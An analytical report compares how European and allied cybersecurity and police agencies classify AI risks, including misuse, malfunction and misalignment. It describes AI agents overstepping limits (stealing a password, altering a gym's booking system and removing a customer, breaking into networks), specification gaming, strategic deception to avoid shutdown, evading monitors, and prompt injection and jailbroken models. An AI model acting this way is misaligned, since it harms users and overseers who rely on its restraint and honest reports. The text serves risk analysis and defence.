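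An agent that steals an employee's password to deliver its report on time is hard to place in ENISA's categories. ENISA defines a malfunction as the insufficient functioning of hardware or software, but this agent worked well enough to finish its task. Unintentional damage has to end in "a failure or reduction in usefulness", but the company got its report and all its systems still work. The theft looks most like nefarious activity, but ENISA defines that category by malicious acts, and no person acted maliciously.

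ENISA's method makes misalignment hard to classify. Under ISO 27005, a threat is something that can harm an asset, and ENISA always treats the AI system as the asset. A misaligned agent is also the source of the threat. ENISA's way of assessing safety also misses this problem, because an agent can do something dangerous even when its software is uncorrupted and available.

Fixing this would have taken only a small change. ENISA already included insiders who have access to a company's network and harm it without malice, and an AI agent with its own account is in a similar position. In 2020, however, ENISA was mostly considering models that classify images or make predictions, which have few opportunities to steal anything. The catalogue was also meant to cover threats to AI, so leaving out threats from AI is at most a borderline omission. But ENISA did include the effects of biased AI on the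 people it misjudges, so its scope was not strictly limited to harm to the system or its owner.

### An annual report organised by attacker

ENISA also publishes a general report on cyber threats each year, the ENISA Threat Landscape, in which AI is one subject among many. *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* (Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,875 incidents from July 2024 to June 2025. Most of the information came from open sources. EU member states and ENISA's partners supplied the rest anonymously.

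ENISA's annual reports acknowledge the weaknesses of a collection of reported incidents. Hacktivists and ransomware gangs often announce their own attacks, while espionage may go undiscovered for six months to more than four years. Reports of a threat can also rise only because readers have become more interested in it. Distributed denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops responding, made up 76.7 per cent of the incidents. Hacktivists carried out most of these, generally with very little effect.

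The glossary defines a cyber incident as an event that compromises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of systems or data, a definition that again requires no attacker. But after a chapter on the sectors affected, the main chapters cover cybercrime, state-aligned groups, foreign information manipulation and hacktivism. Accidents can come up in these four chapters, but they don't clearly belong in any of them. The 2020 catalogue, by contrast, had separate categories for failures and unintentional damage.

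The part on AI, "Predictable use of AI", covers AI as both a tool and a target for attackers. Criminals used jailbroken or retrained language models such as WormGPT and FraudGPT. Groups linked to China, Iran and North Korea used Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT, mainly as research assistants. A North Korean group used AI to produce convincing LinkedIn profiles. Criminals also spread malware through fake websites for popular AI tools, a scheme that doesn't require them to use AI.

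Attackers also poisoned machine-learning models that developers download, and researchers found a way to hide instructions in the configuration files that AI coding assistants read. Boutemeur and colleagues judge from the public evidence that misuse of AI is more common than attacks on it.

ENISA's annual reports briefly mention one danger that begins with a malfunction. AI coding assistants sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist. In "slopsquatting", an attacker publishes a malicious package under one of these invented names and waits for a programmer to install it. Like Europol's early reports, ENISA's bring up a malfunction because an attacker can exploit it.

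### Where the 80 per cent came from

In the executive summary, Boutemeur and colleagues write that by early 2025 AI-supported phishing "reportedly" made up over 80 per cent of the social engineering observed worldwide. Social engineering means tricking people into giving something away or letting someone in, and it includes phone calls and text messages as well as emails.

The narrower claim in the part on AI is that over 80 per cent of phishing emails identified between September 2024 and February 2025 used AI "to some extent". The footnote cites a report by KnowBe4, a company that sells email security and employee training. KnowBe4's *The Clock Is Ticking* gives the figure as 82.6 per cent of the phishing emails that its own researchers analysed. Security Today's *82 Percent of Phishing Emails Used AI* (2025) says the data came from KnowBe4 Defend, one of the company's products. Security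 Magazine's *82% of all phishing emails utilized AI* says the emails "exhibited some use of AI".

So a figure for the emails one company had examined became a figure for all identified phishing emails, and then for all social engineering worldwide. The original figure may well be right for KnowBe4's sample, but "some use of AI" could mean anything from corrected punctuation to a fully automated campaign, and the figure depends heavily on how KnowBe4 detected AI use. The company also has a commercial reason to emphasise the danger. ENISA's own data on 4,875 incidents support a different claim, that phishing in a broad sense, with or without AI, accounted for about 60 per cent of initial intrusions.

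The word "reportedly" adds some caution, but it does not correct the change in what the number measures. Many readers of a long report will read only the summary, which gives the least supported version.

### Twenty-six footnotes

KnowBe4's report exists, but some sources cited by ENISA appear not to. After ENISA published two threat reports in October and November 2025, researchers at the Westfälische Hochschule, a German university of applied sciences, found passages that seemed inconclusive and tried the links in the footnotes, many of which did not work. According to heise online's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*, which cites the magazine Der Spiegel, 26 of the 492 footnotes in one report were wrong, and the researchers found strong signs that an AI tool had invented the false sources.

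Boutemeur and colleagues' report came out in October 2025 and has 492 footnotes, so it is almost certainly the one with the 26 errors. The log at the end of its corrected version has entries for December 2025 and January 2026, both reading "References edited". The summary still contains the 80 per cent claim.

The errors are beyond doubt, but it is a little less certain how many of them AI caused. Scroll.in reports that ENISA admitted that AI-invented sources had got into both reports, which makes an AI tool the likely cause of at least some of the 26 errors. It may not have caused all of them, since a link can also fail when someone reorganises a website. *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, refers more cautiously to "AI-generated or otherwise erroneous references" and adds that ENISA's revised version corrected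 some of the links.

This was an ordinary malfunction. A tool meant to help with references invented some, although nobody had attacked it, and there is no reason to think it was pursuing a goal of its own. The harm was modest, since about one footnote in twenty was wrong. But security staff use these footnotes to find the technical details of an attack, and a reader who finds one invented source will doubt the others.

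ENISA had described this sort of problem in its 2020 catalogue, and someone applying the catalogue to the agency's own office could have foreseen the mistake. The entry "Compromise and limit AI results", which appears under both nefarious activity and unintentional damage, covers users who do not understand what a model can do or what its results mean. Another entry covers missing checks on data quality.

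The next annual report, *ENISA Threat Landscape 2026* (ENISA, 2026), was published in September 2026 and opens with a disclaimer. It states that AI had a limited part in collecting and processing data, that experts checked all the results, that the report contains no AI-generated content and that every reference was accessible at the time of publication. These are sensible precautions against invented sources, but they would not have caught the problem with the 80 per cent claim, because its source was real.

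The 2026 edition covers incidents from 2025. Denial-of-service attacks accounted for 51.3 per cent of the recorded activity and unauthorised access for 39.5 per cent. In the executive summary, ENISA says that criminals, state-linked groups and people who spread disinformation continue to integrate AI into their malicious activities. ENISA again organises the main chapters by type of attacker. *Europe's technology backbone is becoming a cyber target* (Pogorelec, 2026) lists the growing misuse of AI systems as a threat alongside ransomware and phishing.

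ENISA also makes a broader assessment of the EU's cybersecurity every two years. In the latest one, it called the threat level "substantial" and pointed to geopolitical instability and breakthroughs in AI (Kitson, 2026, *European cyber security watchdog*). The Euronews title *AI is industrialising cyberattacks, says EU cybersecurity agency* (2026) gives a fair idea of ENISA's warnings by November of that year.

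### Frontier AI and the race to patch

In July 2026, ENISA addressed the most capable AI models directly in *ENISA's view on Cybersecurity in the Frontier AI Era*, a short set of recommendations for governments, companies and security teams. ENISA (2026) argues that these models are changing the contest between people who find software flaws and people who repair them. The time between a flaw's discovery and its use in an attack has fallen from years to months, and may now be hours or minutes. ENISA expects openly available models to catch up with the leading ones within 9 to 12 months.

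One unnamed company told ENISA that it had registered about 80 flaws in the first quarter of 2025 and nearly 500 in the first quarter of 2026. When it began using tools based on frontier AI, it found about 500 a day. These figures come from a single company, and several of ENISA's other numbers again come from the security industry. But companies that repair software have to pay for the repairs, so they have less reason to exaggerate than a vendor of email filters does.

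ENISA also quotes CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for the EU's institutions. CERT-EU worries most that the latest models can combine several small flaws into a working attack, which used to take a specialist. ENISA adds that frontier models can run a whole attack campaign autonomously, from scouting the target to stealing the data.

Some of the dangers in the recommendations involve no attacker. Committees that approve software changes may be too slow to stop an automated attack, so operators of critical services may have to let machines install fixes without human approval. ENISA warns that an automatic update could accidentally bring down a system, and that AI-written fixes could introduce new flaws.

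Volunteers who maintain free software had already faced a related problem. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, closed their scheme for reporting flaws in January 2026 because they could not keep up with the volume of reports, many of them written with AI and poorly checked. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural perspective fits this problem better than misuse or accident does, because AI had made reports much easier to write than to check, so even people who meant well could cause it.

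In its paper on cybersecurity in the age of frontier AI, ENISA does not consider that an AI agent might break into a system without anyone telling it to. Such a break-in would seem to fall within the paper's subject, so this is an omission, but a mild one. ENISA says that the paper covers only some of the immediate and medium-term challenges. It also made its last edits on 18 and 19 June, while the OpenAI agents' break-ins took place between May and July.

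ENISA also defers in part to the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and to the accompanying Code of Practice. The European AI Office can investigate these developers and fine them up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. The Code also covers loss of control, but the only risk ENISA names when it explains these duties is large-scale cyberattacks.

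Much of ENISA's advice would help against a misaligned agent anyway. ENISA tells organisations to act as if an intruder were already inside, divide up their networks, and secure the computers and browsers that AI agents run on. It also wants developers to train models with constraints stronger than a guardrail, but does not explain what these would be.

Other parts of the advice could increase the risk. ENISA suggests using advanced models to run continuous simulated attacks on live systems, so that defenders find the weak points first. This may well be worth doing, but it puts a model skilled at breaking in close to systems it could damage, and directs it to look for ways in. ENISA asks for human review in several places, but it also describes human approval as the main source of delay and says little about how reviewers can be both careful and fast enough.

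The European Commission's action plan on AI and cybersecurity gives ENISA a chance to look into misalignment. According to Matheson's *European Commission publishes action plan on cybersecurity and artificial intelligence*, ENISA and the Commission's research centre are to develop a secure testing platform for AI with advanced cyber capabilities by the end of 2026. The testers could measure only how many flaws a model finds, or they could also give it a defensive task with limited permissions and check whether it stays within them.

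## AI guidance from the German, French and British cybersecurity agencies

ENISA covered accidents extensively in its 2020 catalogue, but it organises its annual threat reports by type of attacker. The kind of document may explain this difference better than any change of mind. A threat forecast is an estimate of what hostile people will do next. Engineering guidance helps people who build or run a system to prevent problems, including those caused by bad design as well as by hackers. Germany's BSI, France's ANSSI and Britain's NCSC have published both kinds between them, so it is possible to check whether agencies acknowledge more readily in guidance than in forecasts that AI can fail without an attacker.

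### Nine risks without bad intentions

BSI released its report on generative AI in May 2023 and revised it in April 2024 and January 2025. The report, *Generative AI Models* (Alt, Ibisch and colleagues, 2024), is for companies and public authorities that are considering such models. Version 2.0, from January 2025, lists 28 risks by origin. Nine arise when people use a model properly, seven when people misuse it, and twelve when someone attacks it.

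Five of the nine risks in proper use are malfunctions in a fairly strict sense. A model may misread a request, invent facts, reproduce prejudices or personal data from its training material, or write insecure code. It may also become repetitive and incoherent if its developers train it on the output of other AI models. The other four are conditions that make problems more likely or harder to notice, such as dependence on the company that runs the model, or automation bias, which is trusting a machine too much because it sounds competent.

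Misreading can cause more harm than a bad answer. Alt and colleagues explain that a language model does not distinguish instructions from other text. If a user asks for a summary of a web page that contains a sentence in the imperative, the model may try to follow that sentence as an instruction. An application that acts on the model's output might then buy something the user does not want, or send or delete emails. This can happen without an attack, because ordinary pages such as recipes also contain imperatives.

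BSI also lists invented facts as a separate risk, one that arises even when language models are used properly. Under misuse, Alt and colleagues describe slopsquatting, the trick with invented software packages that ENISA also reports. BSI guarded against invented facts in its own work too. It used a language model to help translate the report into English, told readers so, and had the text proofread for invented content.

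None of the 28 risks is misalignment. The word "alignment" appears only among the countermeasures, where it means training a model on human ratings of its answers. Alt and colleagues list this training as a defence against 17 of the risks, including all seven kinds of misuse. They concede that a trained model may still "deviate from human standards", by which they mean mainly bias and discrimination, and advise users to check whether this matters for their purposes.

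They also warn that attackers could submit false ratings in bulk to corrupt the training. They do not consider that honest ratings might teach a model the wrong lesson, as in the experiment on human feedback that Bengio and colleagues describe. This is a fairly minor omission, since BSI says its list is not exhaustive and was writing more about models that produce text, images and video than about agents.

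Several of BSI's countermeasures work whatever the cause of a problem. Alt and colleagues want companies to give applications based on language models as few rights as possible, and suggest that users confirm critical actions with a button after seeing what prompted them. They also recommend automated monitoring for undesirable behaviour, whether it results from proper use, misuse or an attack.

### What ANSSI leaves outside its guide

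ANSSI's guide, published in April 2024 and titled *Security recommendations for a generative AI system* in English, has a narrower scope than BSI's. It excludes security issues linked to data quality and to "the performance of an AI model from a business point of view", along with ethics, privacy and the protection of personal data. This leaves out much of what BSI lists under proper use. A chatbot that gives customers wrong answers, for example, has a performance problem, and a biased one probably has an ethical problem.

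These exclusions follow from how the agency defines its job. In *Cybersécurité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle*, ANSSI defines the cybersecurity of an AI system by analogy with that of an ordinary system, to mark out which weaknesses count as security vulnerabilities. ANSSI told readers what the guide would not cover, so the absence of these subjects does not count as an omission. It is less clear where misalignment belongs, because an agent that steals a password to finish a report on time has breached security but can appear to perform well from a business point of view if nobody notices the theft.

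ANSSI's guide may not cover agents at all. Campus Cyber, a French cybersecurity centre, published a companion to ANSSI's recommendations, *Guide d’implémentation des recommandations de sécurité pour un système d’IA générative* (2026). Its preamble says that "ce guide" ("this guide") does not deal with agents, but the phrase could refer to either ANSSI's guide or the companion.

In February 2025 ANSSI followed up with a risk analysis, *Développer la confiance dans l’IA à travers une approche par les risques*, which the NCSC and other agencies co-signed. ANSSI describes it as a high-level analysis of cyber risks, meant to help each organisation assess its own AI systems and choose security measures. It builds on guidelines for secure AI development that more than 20 organisations had worked on in 2023. The French title refers to developing trust in AI, which takes more than good security because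 a secure model can still be wrong.

CERT-FR (2026), ANSSI's incident response team, published France's counterpart to the threat forecasts, a summary of the threat that generative AI may pose and of the threats to generative AI itself. The foreword describes language models as tools that defenders use to improve security and attackers misuse to improve their attacks. This is close to ENISA's old distinction between malicious use of AI and protection of AI. For recommendations, CERT-FR refers readers to ANSSI's guide.

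### The British forecast to 2027

On 7 May 2025 the NCSC published a forecast, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, which updates one from January 2024. It draws on classified intelligence as well as industry, academic and public sources. Its judgements use set phrases, such as "highly likely" and "realistic possibility", that each stand for a range of probabilities.

The NCSC says AI will almost certainly make parts of cyber intrusions more effective. It considers it highly likely that the most important development will be AI that helps people find software flaws and write code to exploit them. Attackers already need only days to exploit a flaw after its disclosure, and the NCSC expects AI to shorten this time further. It sees only a remote chance that everyone will have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027, so it expects a divide between systems that keep up and a large proportion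 that do not.

The guidance also covers attacks on AI systems. As companies connect AI to their data and machinery, intruders can use prompt injection or a tampered component to move from the AI system into the rest of the network.

The NCSC warns that developers who want to lead the market may put an early release ahead of security, which is the closest it comes to describing a cause without an attacker. Zwetsloot and Dafoe would call this a structural cause, since competition pushes everyone the same way. In the NCSC's account, however, harm occurs only when a criminal or hostile state exploits the insecure product. The forecast does not cover AI systems that fail or exceed their instructions by themselves.

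The NCSC limited the forecast to the use of AI in cyber intrusion, and said that it left out wider threats such as influence operations. Given that scope, it is hard to fault the forecast for not covering malfunction. Misalignment is less clear-cut, because an agent that breaks into a network on its own initiative has carried out an intrusion. The NCSC may have regarded misalignment as a matter for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, but it did not say so in the forecast.

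The NCSC considered fully automated advanced attacks unlikely before 2027 because skilled people would have to stay involved. That judgement has aged badly, as ENISA wrote fourteen months later that frontier models could run a whole attack campaign autonomously. The forecast is not strictly wrong, since unlikely things happen and ENISA was describing what models can do. The NCSC had also warned that technical surprise was likely. But its forecast covered only attackers who automate their attacks, and did not address whether an AI system might start an attack without a human attacker.

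### Text that a model obeys

The NCSC's work on prompt injection is much closer to engineering. In December 2025 its technical director for platforms research, David C, published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which compares hidden instructions for AI with the older problem of SQL injection. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into, say, the name field of a web form, and a badly written website carries it out. Good database software can prevent this by keeping commands and data strictly apart.

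Language models do not separate instructions from outside content. A developer puts both into a single prompt, and David C writes that current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" within it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, he concluded that this weakness may never be fully mitigated and that defenders should focus on reducing its impact. TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns* reports his advice to treat a language model as a "confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a trusted program that someone tricks into misusing its authority.

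BSI had described the same weakness in two places. In discussing attacks, it warns of instructions deliberately hidden in websites, emails or documents, and in discussing proper use, it warns of ordinary text that a model mistakes for an instruction. The April 2024 version had a separate entry for this mistake. The NCSC was writing about attackers and had no need to mention the accidental version, but its advice covers both. If an email assistant cannot delete anything without permission, it makes little difference whether the instruction to delete came from an attacker or from ordinary text that the assistant misread.

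BSI has since issued guidelines on manipulated inputs to language models. According to Security Affairs' *Germany’s BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs*, the guidelines recommend filters, secure prompts and monitoring for anomalies, but these measures do not guarantee immunity. Filters that look for suspicious text would do little against a misaligned agent, which may misbehave without any text from outside.

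### Six agencies on cheating and deception

A year after its forecast, the NCSC co-wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which describes misalignment explicitly. Six agencies wrote the document, from Britain, the United States, Australia, Canada and New Zealand, the members of the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance. The cybersecurity centre of the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) is listed first. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Multi-Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), dates the publication to 1 May 2026 and calls it the alliance's first cybersecurity guidance specifically on AI agents.

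The agencies state at the start that they cover risks "arising from agentic AI behaviour" as well as threats and vulnerabilities. Under the heading "Goal misalignment and unintended behaviour", they warn that an agent may find a shortcut that technically achieves its goal but defeats the purpose. Their example is an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible, which turns off security updates because they require restarts. AI researchers call this specification gaming. CycleGAN, the network in Europol's 2020 report that learned to cheat, is a similar example.

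ASD and its partners write that agents may behave differently under evaluation, and that some AI systems have shown a capacity for "strategic deception", by giving false information or hiding their abilities and intentions. An agent might misrepresent its actions to avoid a shutdown, or conceal a vulnerability it has found. That last possibility should worry anyone who follows ENISA's suggestion to let advanced models search live systems for weak points. However, the agencies cite no study or incident for any of these claims.

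They pay more attention to attackers than these passages suggest. Each of their five groups of risks comes with a fictional scenario. In the one for behaviour, a malicious insider asks an agent to install a security patch and also to "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, exactly as instructed. This is misuse, so it is an odd introduction to the pages on agents that don't follow their instructions. In the scenarios on excessive privileges and poor design, outsiders break in through a compromised tool or component.

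Attackers are less prominent in the other two scenarios. In one, a coordination flaw makes agents pass vague tasks back and forth until the system is overloaded, and a malicious or badly configured tool then makes things worse. In the other, several agents jointly get a payment or a record wrong, and nobody can tell which one caused the error. The guidance also discusses "rogue agents", but it means agents that somebody has compromised, for instance with stolen credentials, rather than agents that have turned against their owners unprompted.

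Much of the advice makes sense only if the agent itself may be the problem. The agencies want to stop agents from changing their own privileges or writing to the logs of their actions. They say that people, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. They also advise operators to compare the goals an agent is pursuing with the goals they approved, to compare its stated intentions with its behaviour, and to test regularly whether it can get past its monitors.

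The agencies write that current testing methods can miss critical problems and make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. Validation is even harder when an agent behaves better during a test than afterwards. BSI raised a similar difficulty in 2025, noting that some harmful behaviour appears only at a certain time or in a certain setting. But BSI was discussing behaviour that an attacker had planted by poisoning the training data. In the 2026 guidance, such behaviour can come from developers who optimise an agent to do well on tests.

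Some of the suggested checks may also be weaker than they look. For example, the agencies recommend having redundant agents validate each other's outputs, but do not say that the agents should run on different models. Agents that run on the same model may well miss the same errors.

The agencies' general advice is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, assume that they may behave unexpectedly, and prioritise reversibility over efficiency. This is somewhat inconsistent with the opening sentence, where the agencies note that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence.

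### A place in a gym class

On 10 August 2026, ABC News reported that someone's AI assistant had modified an Australian gym's booking system without approval to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. The next day, ASD (2026) published a notice that classed the incident under goal misalignment and explained specification gaming to the general public.

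The harm was small, and nobody had attacked the gym or asked the assistant to cheat, but ASD, a security agency, still treated the case as its concern. It advised users to have a person approve an agent's actions, and warned businesses that agents might quickly find and exploit weaknesses in their websites. The gym presumably had such a weakness, since its system let a customer's software move other people around.

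Germany and France did not co-write the Five Eyes guidance, but their cybersecurity agencies, BSI and ANSSI, wrote a joint paper, *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust*, which ANSSI posted on its website in May 2026. Zero trust is a security approach in which no user or program is trusted merely because it is inside the network. The agencies recommend limiting the access rights of systems based on language models, making their decisions transparent and having people supervise the critical ones.

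BSI was also preparing advice on agents. A 2026 article on the regional news site osna.fm is titled *BSI Issues AI‑Agent Security Guidelines, Urges IT Experts Only to Use OpenClaw*, but the spokesperson it cites said only that BSI was working on criteria and best practices. The risk the article mentions is that criminals could exploit AI agents for cyberattacks.

### Forecasts and guidance compared

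For the French documents, the table gives only the stated scope, which cannot establish what the full texts contain or leave out.

| Document | Misuse | Attack on AI | Malfunction | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alt and colleagues, BSI (guidance) | Fake content, fraud, malware | Poisoned data, prompt injection | Invented facts, text misread as instructions | Not a listed risk; alignment is a countermeasure |
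| ANSSI recommendations (guidance) | Not settled by scope | Threats to generative AI | Data quality and performance excluded | Not settled by scope |
| ANSSI risk analysis (guidance) | Not settled by scope | Cyber risks to AI systems | Not settled by scope | Not settled by scope |
| CERT-FR (threat summary) | Attackers' use of generative AI | Threats to generative AI | Not settled by scope | Not settled by scope |
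| NCSC (forecast) | Finding and exploiting flaws, deceiving people | Prompt injection, tampered components | None | None |
| ASD and partners (guidance) | Insider who has logs deleted | Prompt injection, stolen identities | Invented facts, cascading errors | Specification gaming, deception |

Guidance seems more likely than forecasts to cover failures that happen without an attacker. BSI and the Five Eyes agencies discuss such failures at length in their guidance, while the NCSC's forecast does not mention them. But ANSSI's recommendations, which are also guidance, exclude a good part of the subject. Accidents are easy to include when writing for engineers, but an agency still has to decide that they count as security.

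The NCSC provides the clearest comparison because it wrote the forecast and helped write the guidance on agents. But the two documents are a year apart, and agents became much more capable in that year. The documents also cover different subjects, and five other agencies contributed to the guidance. The time gap cannot explain everything, though, because BSI's April 2024 version already had eleven entries on risks in proper use, more than a year before the NCSC's forecast.

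Timing probably matters more for misalignment. In January 2025 BSI covered malfunction thoroughly but barely covered misalignment. The Five Eyes agencies covered both in May 2026, when writing about software that can pursue a goal over many steps and has the permissions to do damage along the way.

The NCSC also has a harder job when it forecasts, because it has to attach a probability to nearly every judgement. This is difficult for a danger with few recorded cases and no known adversary whose plans it could study. In the guidance on agents, the NCSC and its partners only had to say that deception can happen. A company that reads both documents learns how to watch an agent for signs of deception, but not whether this is more urgent than protecting its passwords.

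## Europol's 2025 and 2026 assessments and autonomous AI

Europol also makes forecasts, and since 2025 some of them have been about AI that commits crimes with little or no supervision. The *European Union Serious and Organised Crime Threat Assessment* (2025) is the latest of Europol's four-yearly reports on organised crime. Riehle (2025), in *EU-SOCTA 2025*, calls it the agency's flagship report and dates it to 18 March 2025. The assessment covers crimes ranging from ransomware to eel smuggling, and AI comes up in most of the chapters.

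### One sentence on AI-controlled networks

Europol identifies three things that are changing organised crime: AI and other new technologies, the move online, and the growing damage to society, some of which gangs do on behalf of foreign states. The main passage on AI takes up about a page. Generative AI lets criminals write to victims in many languages, clone voices and produce images of child abuse. AI also automates phishing and large cyber-attacks, so criminals can reach more people with fewer resources.

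Europol adds that fully autonomous AI "could pave the way for entirely AI-controlled criminal networks", and that this would mark a new era in organised crime. Europol's next paragraph covers the tools criminal networks will have in future, from quantum computing to brain-computer interfaces.

Europol never returns to the forecast. It gives no example or source, and it doesn't define "fully autonomous AI" or explain what an AI would control in such a network. The missing source isn't very significant, because the whole opening chapter has no notes. But the academics who advised Europol wrote, in comments printed after the conclusion, that its data collection and reporting need "clear and consistent definitions". Their comment was general, but defining "fully autonomous AI" would have made this forecast clearer.

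Without a definition, it is hard to say whether any human offender remains. Someone might still control the network, using agents to write the phishing emails and launder the money, then spending the proceeds himself. Or the person who started it might no longer be able to stop it, for instance because he is in prison and nobody else has the passwords. The agents would then continue the fraud he gave them, which is loss of control without misalignment. In a third case, the only one that would involve misalignment, nobody intended a crime. For example, a company might tell its agents to increase revenue, and they might start defrauding its customers because that works.

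The context favours the reading in which the AI has an owner, since the sentences just before the forecast are about criminals who use AI. At the launch, Europol's director, Catherine De Bolle, also spoke of staying ahead of criminal networks' "use of technology", according to Help Net Security's *How AI, corruption and digital tools fuel Europe’s criminal underworld*. The word "entirely" fits this reading less well, because an owner who can stop the whole operation still has a good deal of control.

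The rest of the assessment describes networks of people. Europol writes that family ties, a common language or a shared nationality often hold them together, that some leaders give orders from prison, and that two-thirds of the networks use violence or intimidation. Its analysts record each network's size and its members' nationalities and roles. Much of this would not apply to a group of software agents.

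The forecast probably had little effect on police priorities. Europol recommended seven key threats as priorities, including online fraud, drug trafficking and waste crime, and treated AI as something that makes such crimes easier. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence boosts potential of organised crime in EU tenfold* did quote the forecast in full, but the "tenfold" in its headline is not in the assessment.

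### From "could" to "already"

A year later, Europol described autonomous crime as already happening in *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), its annual assessment of internet crime, published in April 2026. In a short passage in the final chapter, headed "The rise of autonomous cybercrime", Europol writes that cybercriminals "have already begun" using AI agents that can carry out entire criminal workflows "with little to no human involvement". Human offenders clearly remain in this account. Europol expects the agents to help them distance themselves further from their operations, which would make cybercrime harder to see and to pursue.

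The passage is two sentences long and cites no case or source. It describes something as already under way, but it appears in a chapter that Europol introduces as examples of what the future might look like.

Europol is more cautious in the chapter on fraud, where it writes that agentic AI "remains a developing driver for crime" and warns of criminals using it to automate "parts of the criminal process". These statements and the later one could both be true, since a few criminals may be well ahead of the rest. The wording of the later passage is also weaker than it seems, because an agent can be "capable of" running a whole fraud even if the fraudster uses it only to write emails.

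Europol's reporting on fraud in 2025 mostly describes partial automation. Criminals use generative AI to write scripts for call centres, help with programming, and impersonate bank helpdesks or the police. Voice chatbots call large numbers of people and pick out promising victims, then human operators take over. In 2020, Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol had imagined a very similar scheme using emails instead of phone calls. Europol now expects an "autonomous digital workforce" to replace the more labour-intensive parts of fraud.

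One of the largest fraud operations in the assessment seems not to have needed AI. Seven Latvians ran a farm of at least 1,200 SIM boxes, devices that hold many SIM cards each and let criminals call and message in bulk. Their service used 40,000 cards registered to people in more than 80 countries and helped customers open over 49 million online accounts. Police arrested the group in October 2025. AI agents may well make fraud even cheaper, but criminals were already committing it on an industrial scale.

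Europol also describes a trade in malicious language models on the dark web, which people reach through anonymising software. Developers either build these models without the restrictions of commercial ones or remove the restrictions from existing models. Criminals can then improve the output by supplying malware samples or fraud guides. Europol predicted such "dark LLMs" in 2023 and now cites an article by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

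A few pages later, however, Europol cites unnamed "industry intelligence" that criminals often rely on jailbroken public models. It calls this a vulnerability for the criminals without explaining why. The reason is presumably that the company running a public model can see users' requests and close their accounts. If jailbroken public models are good enough for many fraudsters, the special criminal models may matter less than their notoriety suggests.

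The evidence is much better for AI-generated images of child sexual abuse than for AI agents. Europol describes a subscription platform with customers in 29 countries. Investigators identified 273 suspects, and police made 25 arrests. The agency reports no comparable case involving agents. It may know of cases it cannot publish, since most of its material comes from police investigations, but outsiders cannot check this.

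The claim is still plausible. In July 2026 ENISA wrote that frontier models could run a whole attack campaign autonomously, and *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) described autonomous agents as "increasingly prevalent" in cyberspace. But ENISA was describing what models can do, and agents can be prevalent without belonging to criminals. It is fairly likely that some criminals had begun to use agents by April 2026, but nothing Europol has published shows how many did, or how much of the work the agents did.

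### Acting alone and acting against instructions

Autonomy, which means acting without supervision, is easy to confuse with misalignment, which means acting against what people intended. A machine that acts without people's supervision sounds like one that acts against their intentions.

Europol's material on ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, is useful for separating them. Europol reports that the newest version of LockBit, a well-known ransomware, checks a computer's location to avoid infecting Russian-language systems. Its makers presumably want to avoid trouble with the Russian authorities.

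Suppose a gang gives an AI agent the same rule and tells it to collect as much ransom as it can. The agent attacks companies in France and Spain while the gang sleeps. It is highly autonomous, and it is doing exactly what the gang wants. If it mistakes a Russian hospital's network for a Bulgarian one and locks the hospital's files, it has malfunctioned. If it recognises the network as Russian but finds a way around the check and attacks anyway, because the ransom counts towards its target, it is misaligned with what the gang wants.

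A system can also be misaligned under close supervision. In their review, Bengio and colleagues describe systems that learned to convince their human judges without being right more often.

| | As intended | Against what people intended |
|---|---|---|
| Close supervision | A fraudster approves each email that a model writes | A model learns to persuade the people who check its answers |
| Little supervision | An agent runs a fraud for its owner | An agent attacks a network that its owner told it to spare |

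Greater autonomy is a good reason to worry more about misalignment, because an agent that nobody is watching has more time to do something unwanted before anyone notices. But Europol writes a great deal about autonomy without mentioning misalignment. Everything the two assessments describe about AI belongs in the "As intended" column, if we count the criminal's intentions.

Neither assessment describes a case in which an agent does something other than what its user wanted. The closest example is a commercial model whose safety filter refuses a criminal's request, but the developer intended that refusal. If someone removes the filter and the model does what the criminal asks, contrary to the developer's intentions, that is misuse, even if the model then needs little supervision.

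Malfunction hardly appears either. In 2023 Europol warned that ChatGPT's answers were often wrong, but the closest the 2025 assessment comes to the subject is a remark that AI and 3D printing will help counterfeiters by "reducing the risk of human error". Europol wants police forces to adopt AI quickly to keep up with criminals, so the reliability of these tools matters in practice to its own readers.

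The omission is more surprising because Europol knows how badly delegation can go among criminals. It reports that cocaine networks use violence mainly against their own members, to keep discipline and punish failed deals. Gangs increasingly hire young people online to carry out attacks, which protects the leaders from identification. But the recruits often know little about the target, and Europol warns that they may hurt the wrong person. On the dark web, operators of illegal markets often disappear with their customers' money.

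A gang leader who keeps his distance from human recruits therefore gives up some control over them. Europol expects AI agents to give him that distance but does not mention the loss of control. It gives no reason why agents should follow orders more reliably than teenage recruits, and a leader cannot frighten an agent into obeying. Europol could have raised the problem of misalignment by applying its analysis of hired criminals to AI agents.

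### The defence that crime reports are about crime

Europol says that the 2025 assessment covers the crime areas within its mandate, and that the 2026 one gives a "law enforcement centric view" of cybercrime. Police can't arrest an AI model, so if an agent does damage and no criminal is behind it, its developer, its operator and perhaps the European AI Office are best placed to respond. It is therefore reasonable for reports on crime to leave such cases out.

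This is a good defence of nearly everything in the two assessments. Fraud and child abuse are harming people now, and a chapter on misaligned agents would not have helped the victims. The 2026 assessment also deals mainly with investigations from 2025 and came out before the OpenAI agents' break-ins of May to July 2026.

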